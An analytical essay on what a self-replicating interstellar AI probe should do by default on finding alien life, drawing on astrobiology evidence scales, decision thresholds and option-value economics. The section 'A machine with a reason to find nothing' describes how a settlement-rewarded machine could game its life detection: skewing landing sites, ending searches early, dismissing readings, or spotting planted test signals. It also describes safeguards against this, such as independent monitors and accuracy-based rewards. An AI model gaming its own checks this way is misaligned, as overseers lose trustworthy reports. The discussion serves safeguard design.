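# What an Expanding AI Should Do by Default When It First Finds Alien Life

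## What has to be decided before the machine leaves?

An expanding AI is an autonomous machine system that travels to new star systems, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them onward. Nobody has built one, but astronomers and engineers have discussed the idea for decades under the names "self-replicating probe" and "von Neumann probe", after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself. Most of them wanted to know why no alien probe has turned up in the solar system. Whoever launches the first such machine from Earth must also decide what a copy should do if it reaches a place that already has living things or meets machines sent by another civilization. This may happen one day, and the copy will have to act long before anyone at home hears the news.

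The machine's default is how it behaves after a discovery until a valid instruction or a stated condition changes that behaviour. The trigger is the evidence that switches it from normal operation to the default. The makers have to settle both before launch. The four main candidates for the default are to only watch, to stop expanding in the neighbourhood, to refer the decision to people, or to act on the machine's own values.

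### How one machine reaches every star

Self-copying has a logical catch. A machine that builds whatever its instructions describe will produce a second machine with no instructions in it. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, give the standard way round this. Two machines, $M_a$ and $M_b$, share one set of instructions $I$ that describes them both. $M_a$ copies the instructions and $M_b$ builds the pair:

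$$I + M_a \to I, \qquad I + M_b \to M_a + M_b$$

Run both, and the result is a complete second set that can do the same again.

Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, describes what the hardware might look like. The travelling part consists of exploring and mining robots plus a slow assembler, some ten million tonnes with fuel. On arrival the robots gather raw materials, the assembler turns them into the parts of a large factory, and the factory builds the next generation. Barlow allows 1,000 years for this work, a cruising speed of 1% of the speed of light, and hops of up to 100 light-years. Each hop then takes 10,000 years of flight and 1,000 years of building, so the frontier advances at

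$$v = \frac{100}{1{,}000 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.009 \text{ light-years per year,}$$

or ten elevenths of the speed of the probes themselves. At that rate the machines cover the galaxy in about ten million years and 1,000 generations. Other estimates, which Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, collects, run from 4 million to 300 million years. The galaxy is around ten billion years old, so even the slow end is quick.

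In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026), pointed out that the makers need only pay for enough probes for one to succeed in copying itself, and spreading through the rest of the galaxy costs them nothing. The expansion then continues for as long as copying outpaces failure, as Ellery (2025) notes in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*. This also makes the choice of default awkward, because nobody has to approve anything after the first launch, whereas an ordinary space programme can reconsider its plans before each one.

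No one could monitor the arrivals, either. Barlow's scheme ends with about 400 billion factories, roughly one per star. Spread over ten million years, that is an average of 40,000 arrivals a year, or one every thirteen minutes, most of them thousands of light-years from Earth. Present-day spacecraft stop when they meet something unexpected. Hein and Baxter describe how a probe with a navigation fault enters a "safe mode", a Mars rover halts in front of an unexpected obstacle, and a machine that meets something really new waits for mission control. Between the stars, that wait lasts from years to many millennia. The makers' instructions also have to survive the copying, and Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that errors would accumulate until the machines themselves broke down.

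### What earlier writers wanted a probe to do

The oldest answer is to make contact. Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, imagined an advanced society that puts a probe in orbit around each of about a thousand nearby stars, at a distance where the temperature suits life. Each probe carries a computer and a large store of information. It listens for radio signals and repeats them, so the inhabitants hear their own broadcasts echoed seconds or minutes later. If they send the echo back, this confirms that someone is listening, and the probe begins its message, perhaps with a television picture of a constellation. Bracewell, who was thinking of probes that might be visiting us, worried that nobody would notice the echo. He does not discuss in the paper how contact might affect the people who did notice it.

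Bracewell's probes did not copy themselves, and the idea of probes that did caused alarm. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman argued, in reply to Tipler, that no sensible civilization would build self-replicating probes. By their estimate, according to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), a single probe that multiplied unchecked could turn the entire mass of the galaxy into copies of itself within two million years. Ellery estimates that this would involve about 150 generations and $10^{47}$ probes, which would then start cannibalising each other. As Wiley reconstructs it, the fear is that a mutation could remove the limit on copying or turn the machines against their makers. But Sagan and Newman assumed a much faster copying rate than Tipler had, as Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) points out, and the alarming numbers depend on that rate.

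Tipler had already answered part of this by pointing out that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in checks that stop a faulty copy from ever working. Wiley adds that exploring the galaxy takes something like $10^{11}$ replications, while a human body goes through about $10^{16}$ cell divisions in a lifetime, often without a single cancer. I don't find the comparison very convincing, because it assumes that an entire mining and manufacturing complex copies itself as reliably as a cell does.

 

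A runaway probe could also do more damage than a tumour, because it could consume the whole galaxy rather than kill one body. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) acknowledges this danger and predicts that a strategic AI would therefore copy itself slowly and under audit.

If Sagan and Newman are right, the makers should not launch the machines, and no default is needed. If the makers launch anyway, they accept the risk on behalf of every species the machines could reach. Better error-checking also doesn't settle what a machine in perfect working order should do when it finds life. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013), the typical probe reaches a new system, scans for signs of life and copies itself, but nothing in that description makes the copying depend on what the scan finds. A default would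 specify whether the probe should still copy itself if it finds life.

Barlow proposed a default response. If the machine finds complex life, it reports home and then either builds its factory and explores the system or does nothing. In both versions it awaits instructions from Earth. If it finds intelligent life, or traces of it, the simplest course is to report and wait for instructions before doing anything else. Barlow admits that this is not the quickest option and leaves the fuller discussion to others.

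In a 2013 essay on probes that humans might send, the former US diplomat Michael Michaud asked what rules of engagement a probe should follow if it meets intelligent life, whether its makers can give it a conscience, and whether it should obey the Prime Directive, *Star Trek*'s rule of non-interference, and watch in secret. Michaud left most of this open, but suggested extending the existing rules against contaminating other worlds so that a probe would stay out of the atmosphere of any planet that may have life. Michaud also sided with Sagan and Newman and warned designers, above all, not to let such machines reproduce. In *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, Cooper (2014) treated reproduction as likely, expected a colonising wave of probes across the galaxy, and concluded that humans must take responsibility for what the probes do.

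Hein and Baxter classify probes by what their AI must be able to do. An Explorer carries out a science plan that its designers fixed in advance. A Philosopher devises its own research in unfamiliar surroundings and may copy itself. A Founder builds on a large scale, up to altering a planet so that people can live there. An Ambassador handles first contact on humanity's behalf. It must not harm the alien culture, and it must not endanger humanity, for instance by revealing where Earth is. It might disguise the direction it came from. Because these two mandates can conflict, Hein and Baxter want the public to debate and agree on a protocol before launch, to guide the AI in balancing the opportunities of contact against the risks of exposure.

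That is the closest thing in this literature to a procedure for choosing a default. It fits an expanding AI imperfectly, because the machine will probably be acting as a Philosopher or a Founder when it needs to act as an Ambassador. The mandate against harm also concerns intelligent aliens, but the first discovery may well be microbes.

### The four defaults

*Observe only* means gathering information about whatever the machine found without contacting it or deliberately affecting it. This applies only to how the machine treats the discovery, so it might still mine an asteroid on the far side of the same system.

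*Local halt* means that the machine stops settlement and resource use within a set region around the discovery but keeps expanding elsewhere. The unused region, called the reserve, could be one moon, a planetary system or a sphere many light-years across, so the rule is incomplete until the makers specify the reserve's size.

Under *referral*, the machine reports the discovery and takes no irreversible step until an authorised body answers. A step is irreversible if neither the machine nor its makers could later undo it, even with all their resources. The body might be an institution on Earth, or it might answer only after a long reflection, a proposed period in which a secure humanity settles major moral questions before taking irreversible steps. The machine can continue reversible work in the meantime, which makes referral looser than Barlow's rule for intelligent life.

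*Own judgement* lets the machine decide and act on the values its makers gave it. It may well watch or ask, but only because it judged that best in the case at hand. The results therefore depend heavily on the quality of the machine's mind, and the engineers disagree about what kind of mind to send. Barlow thought that the job would not require human-level judgement and that limiting the machines' intelligence might be desirable. Wiley treats human cognition as the minimum, and suggests dismissing any runaway scenario that would be unimaginable for a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy. Makers who follow Barlow rule out *own judgement*.

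The defaults can overlap. Barlow's do-nothing rule for living planets, for example, combines referral with a local halt. The defaults differ most clearly when no reply comes from home and no new evidence appears. The observer then keeps watching, the reserve stays empty and the referring machine keeps waiting, but a machine that uses its own judgement can act.

A default, unlike a permanent law, ends when a stated condition is met, so the condition must be one that can be met. "Never land on a living world" is a permanent law, but a ban that lasts only until an authorised body permits landing, or until a thousand-year survey finds nothing alive, is a default. Barlow's plan contains a good example of a stated condition, though it applies to the mission as a whole. The colonies nearest Earth ask every hundred years whether to continue, and if they receive no yes for a thousand years, the building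 of new probes stops everywhere.

A default also doesn't settle the moral questions, and it has to work even if they are never settled. A rover can stop in front of a rock without having established that the rock is dangerous. Makers can tell a machine to leave an alien moon alone without having decided that microbes have rights; they may simply expect the machine to arrive knowing too little. In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, Crawford (2015) counts the moral responsibilities of an intelligent probe, and the morality of colonising inhabited planets, among the problems that need serious thought before humanity gets far into the galaxy, even if absolute answers never come.

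### Three test cases

*Case A* is an ocean moon with ambiguous chemistry, 60 light-years from Earth. The machine finds compounds that could have come from living things or from rock and water. It cannot tell which, and astronomers at home will probably not have settled the matter. Crawford, drawing on the astrobiologist Charles Cockell, explains that no telescope, however sharp, can separate life's contribution from the rest without knowledge of a world's geology and of how gases enter and leave its atmosphere. The machine can measure some of those things on the spot, but its designers chose the instruments based on what they assumed about life at launch, which at Barlow's cruising speed was 6,000 years earlier. Michaud warns that the sensors may miss life, and that a report of no biology could clear the way for colonists. The machine also cannot tell beforehand whether drilling for a better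 sample would damage what it is looking for.

*Case B* is a pre-industrial society 20,000 light-years from Earth, so the machine knows it has found intelligent life. At Barlow's pace, the frontier gets there about 2.2 million years after launch. The society almost certainly did not exist when the machine left, so the makers could not have planned for it in particular. The machine may also have had no warning, because a society without radio or industrial pollution may be undetectable until a probe arrives, as Michaud notes. It does not know what the inhabitants would think of it if they saw it, or whether they would want contact or help. If it asks Earth what to do, an answer will take at least 40,000 years, and it cannot know what the society will have become by then or whether anyone on Earth will be left to reply.

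*Case C* is the frontier of another expanding civilization, one already settling other star systems itself or through an AI it made. The frontier is a billion light-years away. Barlow's probes would take over 100 billion years to get there, so this case assumes machines that cross between galaxies at a large fraction of the speed of light. The frontier's position is also uncertain. If it approaches at 90% of light speed, then when the machine sees it ten light-years away, the frontier is actually one light-year away.

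The machine also does not know what the other civilization wants or how strong it is. Hein and Baxter expect any alien AI to be much older and more capable than a human-made one. They argue from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, that a weaker AI could not prove a stronger one safe even if it had the stronger one's complete code. That claim is too general, since simple programs do verify particular properties of far more complicated ones. The problem remains in practice because the machine will not have the code. It will have only some outdated observations of a distant frontier, and it will not be able to tell whether the behaviour it sees is a considered policy or another machine's default.

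## What should count as finding life?

In Case A, the machine can't tell whether the ocean moon has life. Astrobiologists have the same trouble with nearly every candidate they study, and they have worked out ways to grade evidence by how confident it should make people that life is there. But an expanding AI has to know when to stop, and much weaker evidence may be enough for that.

### How astrobiologists grade the evidence

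A biosignature is a substance, structure or pattern that may be a sign of life. Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021), in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*, proposed a seven-step scale for judging one, the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale. Green was NASA's chief scientist at the time, and the group wanted an alternative to announcing either "life" or "no life". The steps are roughly these:

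1. An instrument detects a possible biosignature.
2. Researchers rule out contamination.
3. They show that life could produce the signal in that kind of environment.
4. They show that every known non-biological source is implausible there.
5. A second, independent sign of life turns up.
6. Further observations rule out the other explanations that scientists proposed after the announcement.
7. Follow-up observations find the biological activity that the first results predicted.

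Green and colleagues applied the scale to ALH84001, a Martian meteorite in which a team reported possible traces of microbes in 1996. They put it at Level 3 because other researchers later found non-biological explanations for its features. They expected the Perseverance rover to reach Level 3 with its own instruments, and thought samples brought back to Earth could reach Level 6 or higher because many laboratories could examine them. An expanding AI can't send samples home. It could build a laboratory on the spot, but it would still lack the wider scientific community that Green and colleagues consider necessary for the highest levels. Copies of the AI would be a poor substitute because they would probably all overlook the same explanation.

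The Ladder of Life Detection, which Marc Neveu and colleagues published in 2018, ranks signs of life by how strong the evidence is. Darwinian evolution is at the top, followed by growth and reproduction, then metabolism. Signs that a place is merely habitable, such as liquid water and a source of energy, are at the bottom. The higher signs are harder to measure, and NASA's *Life Detection Ladder* marks the observation of evolution as impractical on a space mission. It might be practical for an expanding AI, which in Barlow's scheme stays at each site long enough to watch many generations of microbes.

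The Ladder also has eight criteria for a convincing measurement, the last of which is that life must be the hypothesis of last resort. *Life on the Edge* (2025) defends the same principle and focuses on minimising false positives, meaning cases where the sign appears without life. This caution makes sense for scientists, who lose credibility if they wrongly announce alien life.

The CoLD scale's critics think it doesn't guard against that mistake well enough. Level 4 rules out only the non-biological sources that somebody has thought of. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues argue in *Confidence of Life Detection* that reaching Level 4 can justify very high confidence if researchers have searched for alternatives for decades, but almost none if they have barely started. Scientists once knew of no plausible non-biological explanation for oxygen in a planet's atmosphere, and now they know of several.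 In the 1950s the astronomer William Sinton took some bands in the spectrum of Mars as evidence of vegetation, but they came from deuterium in Earth's atmosphere.

Vickers and colleagues would rather use the language of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the strength of the evidence with the extent of agreement among experts. Early in an investigation, experts using this language would often say it's too soon to tell. A committee on Earth can wait for more evidence, but a machine about to start mining has to decide what to do in the meantime. In 2022, another group of astrobiologists replaced the single scale with five questions about the signal and its possible causes. The National Academies found the questions valuable, but doubted that the whole field would adopt any one scheme.

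Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, puts the problem of unknown causes into numbers. Let $f$ be the fraction of planets where life produces the sign, and $c$ the chance that something else produces it. A perfect instrument then detects the sign on a given planet with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)(1 - c).$$

If a tenth of planets show a possible sign of life, the cause could be life on a tenth of them or some unknown chemistry on a tenth of them. Astronomers can't tell which from the count alone. If they assume almost nothing about either rate, they need at least 10,000 planets before they can get strong evidence of life, and NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory would study about 25. Kipping suggests comparing two groups of planets, where life is more likely in the first group and the unknown chemistry is equally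 likely in both. More signs in the first group would then point to life. With 24 planets, 24% of the possible outcomes would give strong evidence, and with 76 or more, at least half would.

Expanding machines wouldn't run short of planets to sample. At the average arrival rate in Barlow's scheme, they would reach 10,000 new systems every three months, although pooling the results across the galaxy would take tens of thousands of years. The bigger limitation is that Kipping's method shows only whether there is life somewhere in the sample, while the machine orbiting the moon in Case A needs to know whether there is life on that moon.

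### Two claims from 2025

K2-18b is a planet about 124 light-years away, 2.6 times as wide as Earth and more than eight times as massive. In 2025 Nikku Madhusudhan's team reported that its atmosphere seemed to contain dimethyl sulfide or a closely related molecule. On Earth, dimethyl sulfide comes mostly from marine plankton. The result was significant at about three sigma, and the data were roughly 20 times as probable with the molecules in the model as without them.

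Other teams soon disagreed. According to *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026), one analysis found that adding dimethyl sulfide improved the evidence by a factor of only 1.3, and another found that hydrocarbons such as propyne did better. Chemists have also proposed ways dimethyl sulfide could form without life. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) notes that researchers even dispute whether the planet could have an ocean.

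Madhusudhan's group has since tried to show that the signal isn't noise. In *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026) searched for more than 150 trace substances on each of ten planets observed with the same instrument on the James Webb Space Telescope. A fault in the instrument should have produced similar signals on all ten. The team found hints of complex molecules on K2-18b and two other temperate planets, and none on the seven that are too hot or too large to be habitable. This is a little like Kipping's comparison of two groups, but it doesn't meet his condition, because cool planets with hydrogen-rich atmospheres may have unknown chemistry that hot ones lack. Binet and colleagues don't claim to have found life, and say that identifying the molecules will take more observations. It is disputed whether K2-18b has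 reached Level 1 on the CoLD scale.

The evidence from the Martian rock is stronger, since a rover has examined it at close range. Perseverance found the rock, Cheyava Falls, in 2024, and in 2025 its science team described the rock's minerals and organic matter as a potential biosignature. The encyclopedia article *Confidence of Life Detection Scale* puts it at Level 1 and says that it would reach Level 4 if scientists eliminated every known non-biological explanation. They haven't done so, and the sample is still on Mars. In Utrecht University's *Missed opportunities in the search for extraterrestrial life*, the astrobiologist Inge Loes ten Kate discusses Martian iron minerals reported in 2025, apparently the ones in this rock. She says that such a pattern of oxidation occurs on Earth only where there is life, but that nobody yet understands how it arose on Mars.

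Neither case would lead a careful scientist to announce alien life, but if a mining machine were about to take Cheyava Falls apart, most careful scientists would want it to wait.

### When to stop

Suppose that stopping costs $C$, that going on would destroy any life present, and that the loss of that life would be $L$, measured in the same units. Let $p$ be the probability that life is there. Stopping then costs $C$ for certain, while going on has an expected cost of $pL$. The machine should stop when

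$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If the planned activity has only a probability $d$ of destroying the life, the threshold rises to $C/(dL)$, so drilling one small hole needs less justification than dismantling the moon.

Now suppose one system in a million has life. The machine's test catches 90% of the living systems and gives a false alarm on 1% of the dead ones. The makers value a living system at a million times the cost of a stop, so $C/L$ is one in a million. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of life after an alarm:

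$$p = \frac{0.9 \times 0.000001}{0.9 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.00009$$

That is about one in 11,000, so nearly every alarm is false. It is also 90 times the threshold, so the machine stops. After a clear result,

$$p = \frac{0.1 \times 0.000001}{0.1 \times 0.000001 + 0.99 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.0000001,$$

a tenth of the threshold, and the machine goes on.

Stopping is worthwhile over many systems even if almost all the alarms are false. A billion systems would include 1,000 with life. Each stop loses a millionth of $L$, so a million needless stops are as bad as losing one living system.

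| Policy | Systems left alone | Living systems lost | Total cost, in units of $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always stop | 1 billion | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stop on an alarm (test catches 90%, 1% false alarms) | about 10 million | 100 | about 110 |
| Stop on an alarm (test catches 99%, 5% false alarms) | about 50 million | 10 | about 60 |

The test in the last row gives five times as many false alarms but is still the better one to carry, because missed life accounts for most of the harm. Green and colleagues call measurements that avoid false positives "stringent" and those that avoid missing life "inclusive". An expanding AI should start with inclusive measurements, although scientists eventually need stringent ones to announce a discovery.

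All this depends on $L$, and people will disagree about how much alien microbes are worth. If the makers judge losing a living system to be only 1,000 times as bad as a stop, the threshold is one in a thousand and the machine does not stop for the alarm. In this example, it stops only if the ratio is above about 11,000. Measurement can't determine $L$, so the makers have to choose a value before launch.

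The probabilities are uncertain too. Vickers and colleagues point out that nobody can responsibly state the chance of a non-biological process producing a given signal when research on such processes has barely begun. The trigger is less sensitive to this uncertainty than one might expect. If the true false-alarm rate in the example were 50% instead of 1%, $p$ after an alarm would still be almost two in a million, and the machine would still stop.

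The starting estimate of how common life is creates a bigger problem. If life exists in only one system in a trillion, a single alarm shouldn't stop anything, but nobody knows whether life is that rare. In *Ascertaining the Uncertainty in Astrobiology*, Gillen accepts that such gaps limit the use of expected-value calculations but denies that they make decisions impossible.

The machines could learn the frequency as they go, but a long run of clear results could then lead them to disregard an alarm. If they begin by treating every frequency as equally likely and then find no life in $N$ systems in a row, the chance of life in the next one is about $1/N$. After a hundred million such systems, an alarm would raise $p$ only to 0.0000009, just below the threshold. The machine would go on, even though some of the earlier systems may have held life its instruments couldn't recognise. Makers could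 prevent this by setting a minimum below which the estimated frequency can't fall.

### Cheap precautions first

The rule gives a different threshold for each precaution, because each has its own cost. Looking from orbit before landing costs almost nothing, so a very slight chance of life justifies it. Abandoning a whole planetary system costs far more. A graded set of triggers might look like this, with purely illustrative numbers:

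| Added precaution | Take it when $p$ exceeds | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Scan from orbit first; sterilise anything that lands | 1 in a billion | Liquid water or organic chemistry |
| No drilling, mining or building on that world | 1 in a million | One ambiguous sign |
| No settlement elsewhere in the system | 1 in 10,000 | Two independent signs |
| A reserve beyond the system | 1 in 100 | Three independent signs |

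In each row, $L$ should be only the extra harm that the added precaution prevents. A ban on mining the moon itself prevents most of the damage, so extending the ban to the next planet prevents less.

With the test from the example, the first alarm in Case A would put the moon off limits but would not quite be enough to close the system. A second, independent alarm would raise $p$ to about 0.008 and close the system. A third would raise $p$ to 42%, which justifies the reserve even though life is still the less likely explanation. Clear results lower $p$, and two are needed to cancel one alarm and bring $p$ back under one in a million. The results have to be independent, since an instrument that misreads a mineral once will probably misread it again. A temporary stop also leaves time for more tests, and what the machine may learn from them is a further reason to stop early.

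The triggers should use $p$ rather than a CoLD level, because Vickers and colleagues showed that the same level can correspond to very different degrees of confidence. The CoLD steps are a good guide to which test to do next. The *Life Detection Knowledge Base* (2025) may be more useful for setting the numbers, since it assesses the risk of false positives and false negatives for different ways of detecting life.

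### Life that the tests would miss

ten Kate, Baqué and colleagues (2026), in *False negatives in the search for extraterrestrial life*, observe that researchers pay little attention to missed life because it poses no immediate risk. That is true of a telescope, which leaves the life it missed unharmed. It stops being true once somebody starts mining, and Utrecht University's account of the work warns that policymakers could approve extraction too early and irreversibly destroy life that nobody had noticed. An expanding AI would run that risk at every stop.

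In 1976 the Viking landers added nutrients to Martian soil and detected gas, as they would have if microbes were feeding. Most scientists attributed the gas to soil chemistry. Gilbert Levin, who led the experiment, maintained that it had found life and that no chemical explanation accounted for all the results (*Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology*, 2026). The chemical explanation is probably right, but a machine using the trigger rule would have stopped.

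Tests are more likely to miss life with unfamiliar chemistry. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Detecting Extraterrestrial Life in Exploration Missions* found that false positives are possible with every method except growing organisms on solid cultures, sequencing DNA and measuring ATP, the molecule that carries energy in Earth's cells. Sequencing and ATP tests find only life that uses those molecules, and cultures work only if someone guesses the right growing conditions, so the methods least prone to false positives are among the worst at finding unfamiliar life.

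A more general test measures how complex a molecule is, on the theory that only life makes very complex molecules in large amounts. Kipping doubts that anyone can be certain what non-living matter can do, and notes that the test needs a mass spectrometer, which the planned space telescope won't have. A machine at the site could carry a spectrometer, and the trigger doesn't require certainty.

The makers might also miss more common kinds of life if they tune their instruments to the first example detected from Earth. Kopparapu (2026), in *The First Remotely Detected Biosignature May Not Be the Most Common*, calculates that a planet like K2-18b gives a signal about 32 times as strong as an Earth-like planet around a similar star. Astronomers can therefore detect it throughout a volume $32^3$, or roughly 30,000, times as large. Life on such planets could be 30,000 times rarer than life on Earth-like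 ones and still be as likely to be found first.

Hidden or sparse life is harder still. Microbes under a kilometre of ice may leave no trace in the atmosphere, and ten Kate gives the simpler example of life under a rock that an instrument views only from above. In 2022 Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden considered whether humans should deliberately send microbes to other planets. Centauri Dreams reports that they conceded nobody can prove a planet lifeless, and that the introduced microbes might wipe out sparse native life or starve it of resources. The trigger rule works better here than requiring proof would, because the machine only needs to push $p$ below the threshold. Where its instruments can't detect life under the ice, finding nothing should barely lower $p$.

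Because a lack of biosignatures doesn't prove that a planet is lifeless, *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (Makukov and shCherbak, 2014) proposes sending microbes to newborn planets, to systems that are still forming, or to the clouds that stars form from, where life is very unlikely to exist yet. An expanding AI could likewise settle young systems first.

However, these places might also produce life later. If the makers count that possible life as fully as existing life, a threshold of one in a million could put most young systems off limits and nearly end the expansion. If they don't count it at all, the machine may dismantle a planet a million years before its first cell. One compromise is to give possible life a smaller $L$, and only where the chemistry is already well advanced, such as in a warm pond full of self-copying molecules. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but leaving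 possible life out of the instructions amounts to giving it no value.

Machines may count as a find too. Kipping's definition of the target includes artificial agents derived from life, and a self-copying probe whose copies vary could meet the Ladder's test of Darwinian evolution. Technology can be much easier to recognise than microbes. Kipping's example is a laser that pulses out the first hundred digits of pi, for which it is hard to imagine a natural cause. Simple radio signals are weaker evidence, because astronomers have proposed that cold hydrogen clouds could produce some of them. The 2026 SETI declaration covers how people on Earth should verify a suspected signal, but an expanding AI must also check whether a strange machine is a distant descendant of its own line. It therefore needs its own version of Level 2, with a record of what its relatives look like and where they have been.

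Neither the CoLD scale nor the Ladder covers sentience, or intelligence without technology. Animals as clever as dolphins could live in an alien ocean and never produce a radio signal. The AI's makers should account for possible sentience from the first alarm, before the machine has detected any animals. Suppose one living world in 1,000 has sentient creatures, and losing them would be 1,000 times as bad as losing microbes. The expected loss from destroying a living world is then about twice the loss from destroying microbes alone, so the threshold falls by half. If the machine later detects animals that learn or avoid injury, the chance of sentience is much higher than one in 1,000, and the threshold should fall much further.

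### A machine with a reason to find nothing

If the makers reward the machine for each system it settles, it loses a reward every time it raises an alarm. It can avoid alarms without falsifying data, through small choices such as landing where life is least likely, ending the search after a week, or blaming an odd reading on contamination. Training could favour these habits without anyone intending it.

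Human scientists have a related weakness. They tend to get the results they expect, which Kipping calls Rosenthal bias. In the extreme case, someone who starts out certain can't learn from any evidence. If a machine puts the chance of life on icy moons at exactly zero, no measurement there will make it stop.

The trigger rule can't correct this by itself, because the machine supplies the numbers. Suppose its test has become so lax that it detects no life at all. A negative result should leave $p$ at one in a million. If the machine still assumes the test catches 90% of life, it calculates $p$ as one in ten million and proceeds. Over a billion systems, it would destroy all 1,000 living ones instead of the 100 that a 90% test would miss, and its records would show no mistakes.

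The makers therefore need to measure how much life the test catches. Physicists who search for gravitational waves have had a few colleagues secretly add fake signals to the data to see whether the rest would find them. A sealed unit aboard the machine could do the same with simulated traces of life, and the machine would have no permission to build until it had caught enough of them. This would expose a detector that misses too much, but it wouldn't show whether the detector can recognise life that the makers never imagined. A clever machine might also learn to tell the fakes from real data.

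The makers could also assign detection to a separate system that gains nothing from settlement and can stop the work without the builder's agreement. Different teams should build the two systems, and the systems should use different instruments. Vickers and colleagues rely on disagreement among scientists to correct for individual blind spots, and two systems with the same design and training would rarely disagree.

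Choosing the landing sites and instruments and setting a minimum search length before arrival would also keep an incomplete search from counting as a clear result. Green and colleagues similarly recommend establishing what each measurement can show before anyone uses it.

Finally, the makers could change the reward. Rewarding the machine equally for stopping and for settling removes its incentive to overlook life, but if stopping is also less work, the machine has an incentive to report life where there is none. It would be better to reward accuracy on the planted samples, the only cases where somebody already knows the right answer. Missing a sample should carry a far larger penalty than a false alarm, because in the example one lost living system is as bad as a million needless stops.

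## How much is it worth to wait?

The trigger rule treats a stop as permanent, so the machine either uses a system or gives it up for good. But in Case A, the machine could leave the moon alone, keep testing for a thousand years and still mine it afterwards. If it dismantles the moon first and then finds cells in the rubble, it can't put the moon back. Waiting therefore has a value that the trigger rule leaves out, and economists have known how to calculate it since 1974.

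### The value of deciding later

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what it would be worth undisturbed. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. This result, known as the irreversibility effect, holds that a rational person who expects to learn more before the next choice will choose a more reversible option now. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that their participants mostly behaved this way.

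Suppose the machine in Case B could release an engineered microbe that cures a common disease among the inhabitants, but could never recall it. With probability 0.7 the cure works and is worth +10. With probability 0.3 the microbe also attacks the inhabitants' crops, and the result is −20. Releasing it now is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = +1,$$

so a machine that had to choose today would release it. If it can wait and learn the truth first, it will release the microbe only if the crops are safe:

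$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7.$$

The quasi-option value is the expected value of deciding after learning minus the value of deciding now on present beliefs. Here it is 7 − 1 = 6, which equals the expected crop damage that waiting avoids. If the machine learns the truth only with probability $q$, and otherwise faces the same odds later, waiting is worth $7q + 1(1 - q)$, so the quasi-option value is $6q$.

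Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give the general form. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the machine doesn't yet know, $B(1, \theta)$ for the later benefit if it acts, and $B(0, \theta)$ for the later benefit if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{QOV} = E[\max\{B(0,\theta),\, B(1,\theta)\}] - \max\{E[B(0,\theta)],\, E[B(1,\theta)]\}.$$

The first term is the value of the better option in each possible world, averaged across worlds. The second is the value of the single option that is better on average. Choosing separately in each world can't do worse than choosing once for all of them, so the quasi-option value is never negative, even if the machine isn't averse to risk.

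Waiting also does harm, because people keep dying of the disease while the machine studies their crops. If curing them sooner is worth more than 6, the machine should release the microbe now.

| Extra benefit of acting now | Act now | Wait and learn | Better choice | Most the machine should pay to learn the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | Wait | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | Wait | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 7 | Act | 0 |

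The quasi-option value is 6 in every row because it measures what learning is worth to a machine that has already decided to hold back. The last column is the ordinary value of information, which depends on what the machine would otherwise have done. Hanemann (1989) separates the two ideas in *Information and the concept of option value*.

Economists have confused quasi-option value with the net advantage of waiting. In 1984 A. M. Freeman argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that Freeman had instead calculated the net advantage, which is negative in the bottom row of the table. Arrow and Fisher had said that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and that planners should weigh those reduced benefits against the costs as usual. They had never claimed that irreversible acts are always wrong.

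In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann apply the idea to a wild relative of corn that grows in Mexico's Sierra de Manantlán. The plant is perennial and resists several viruses, so breeders might use it to make corn cheaper, unless someone develops its habitat first. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefits at $3.111 billion for developing the land and only $0.763 billion for preserving it. The option value still came to $0.328 billion. A planner should therefore wait unless developing the land immediately brings at least that much more than preserving it for now. A planner who overlooked the possibility of learning would develop it for any immediate gain.

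The 1985 paper also describes quasi-option value as a tax on development that corrects for ignoring future learning. The makers of an expanding AI could likewise give the machine a penalty of 6 for releasing the microbe today. They should do this only if the machine is too simple to plan for what it may learn. With the penalty, a machine that already plans for future learning would count the benefit of that learning twice.

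### Waiting before mining

In the mining example, the machine went on after a clear test result because the expected loss from doing so was only a tenth of $C$, the loss from stopping for good. Waiting would avoid that expected loss if it settled the question, so in that case the machine should wait if the loss from the delay is less than a tenth of $C$.

A temporary wait probably gives up much less than that. If the system would stay equally useful for ten billion years, waiting 10,000 years gives up a millionth of its value. The wait is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of settling the question.

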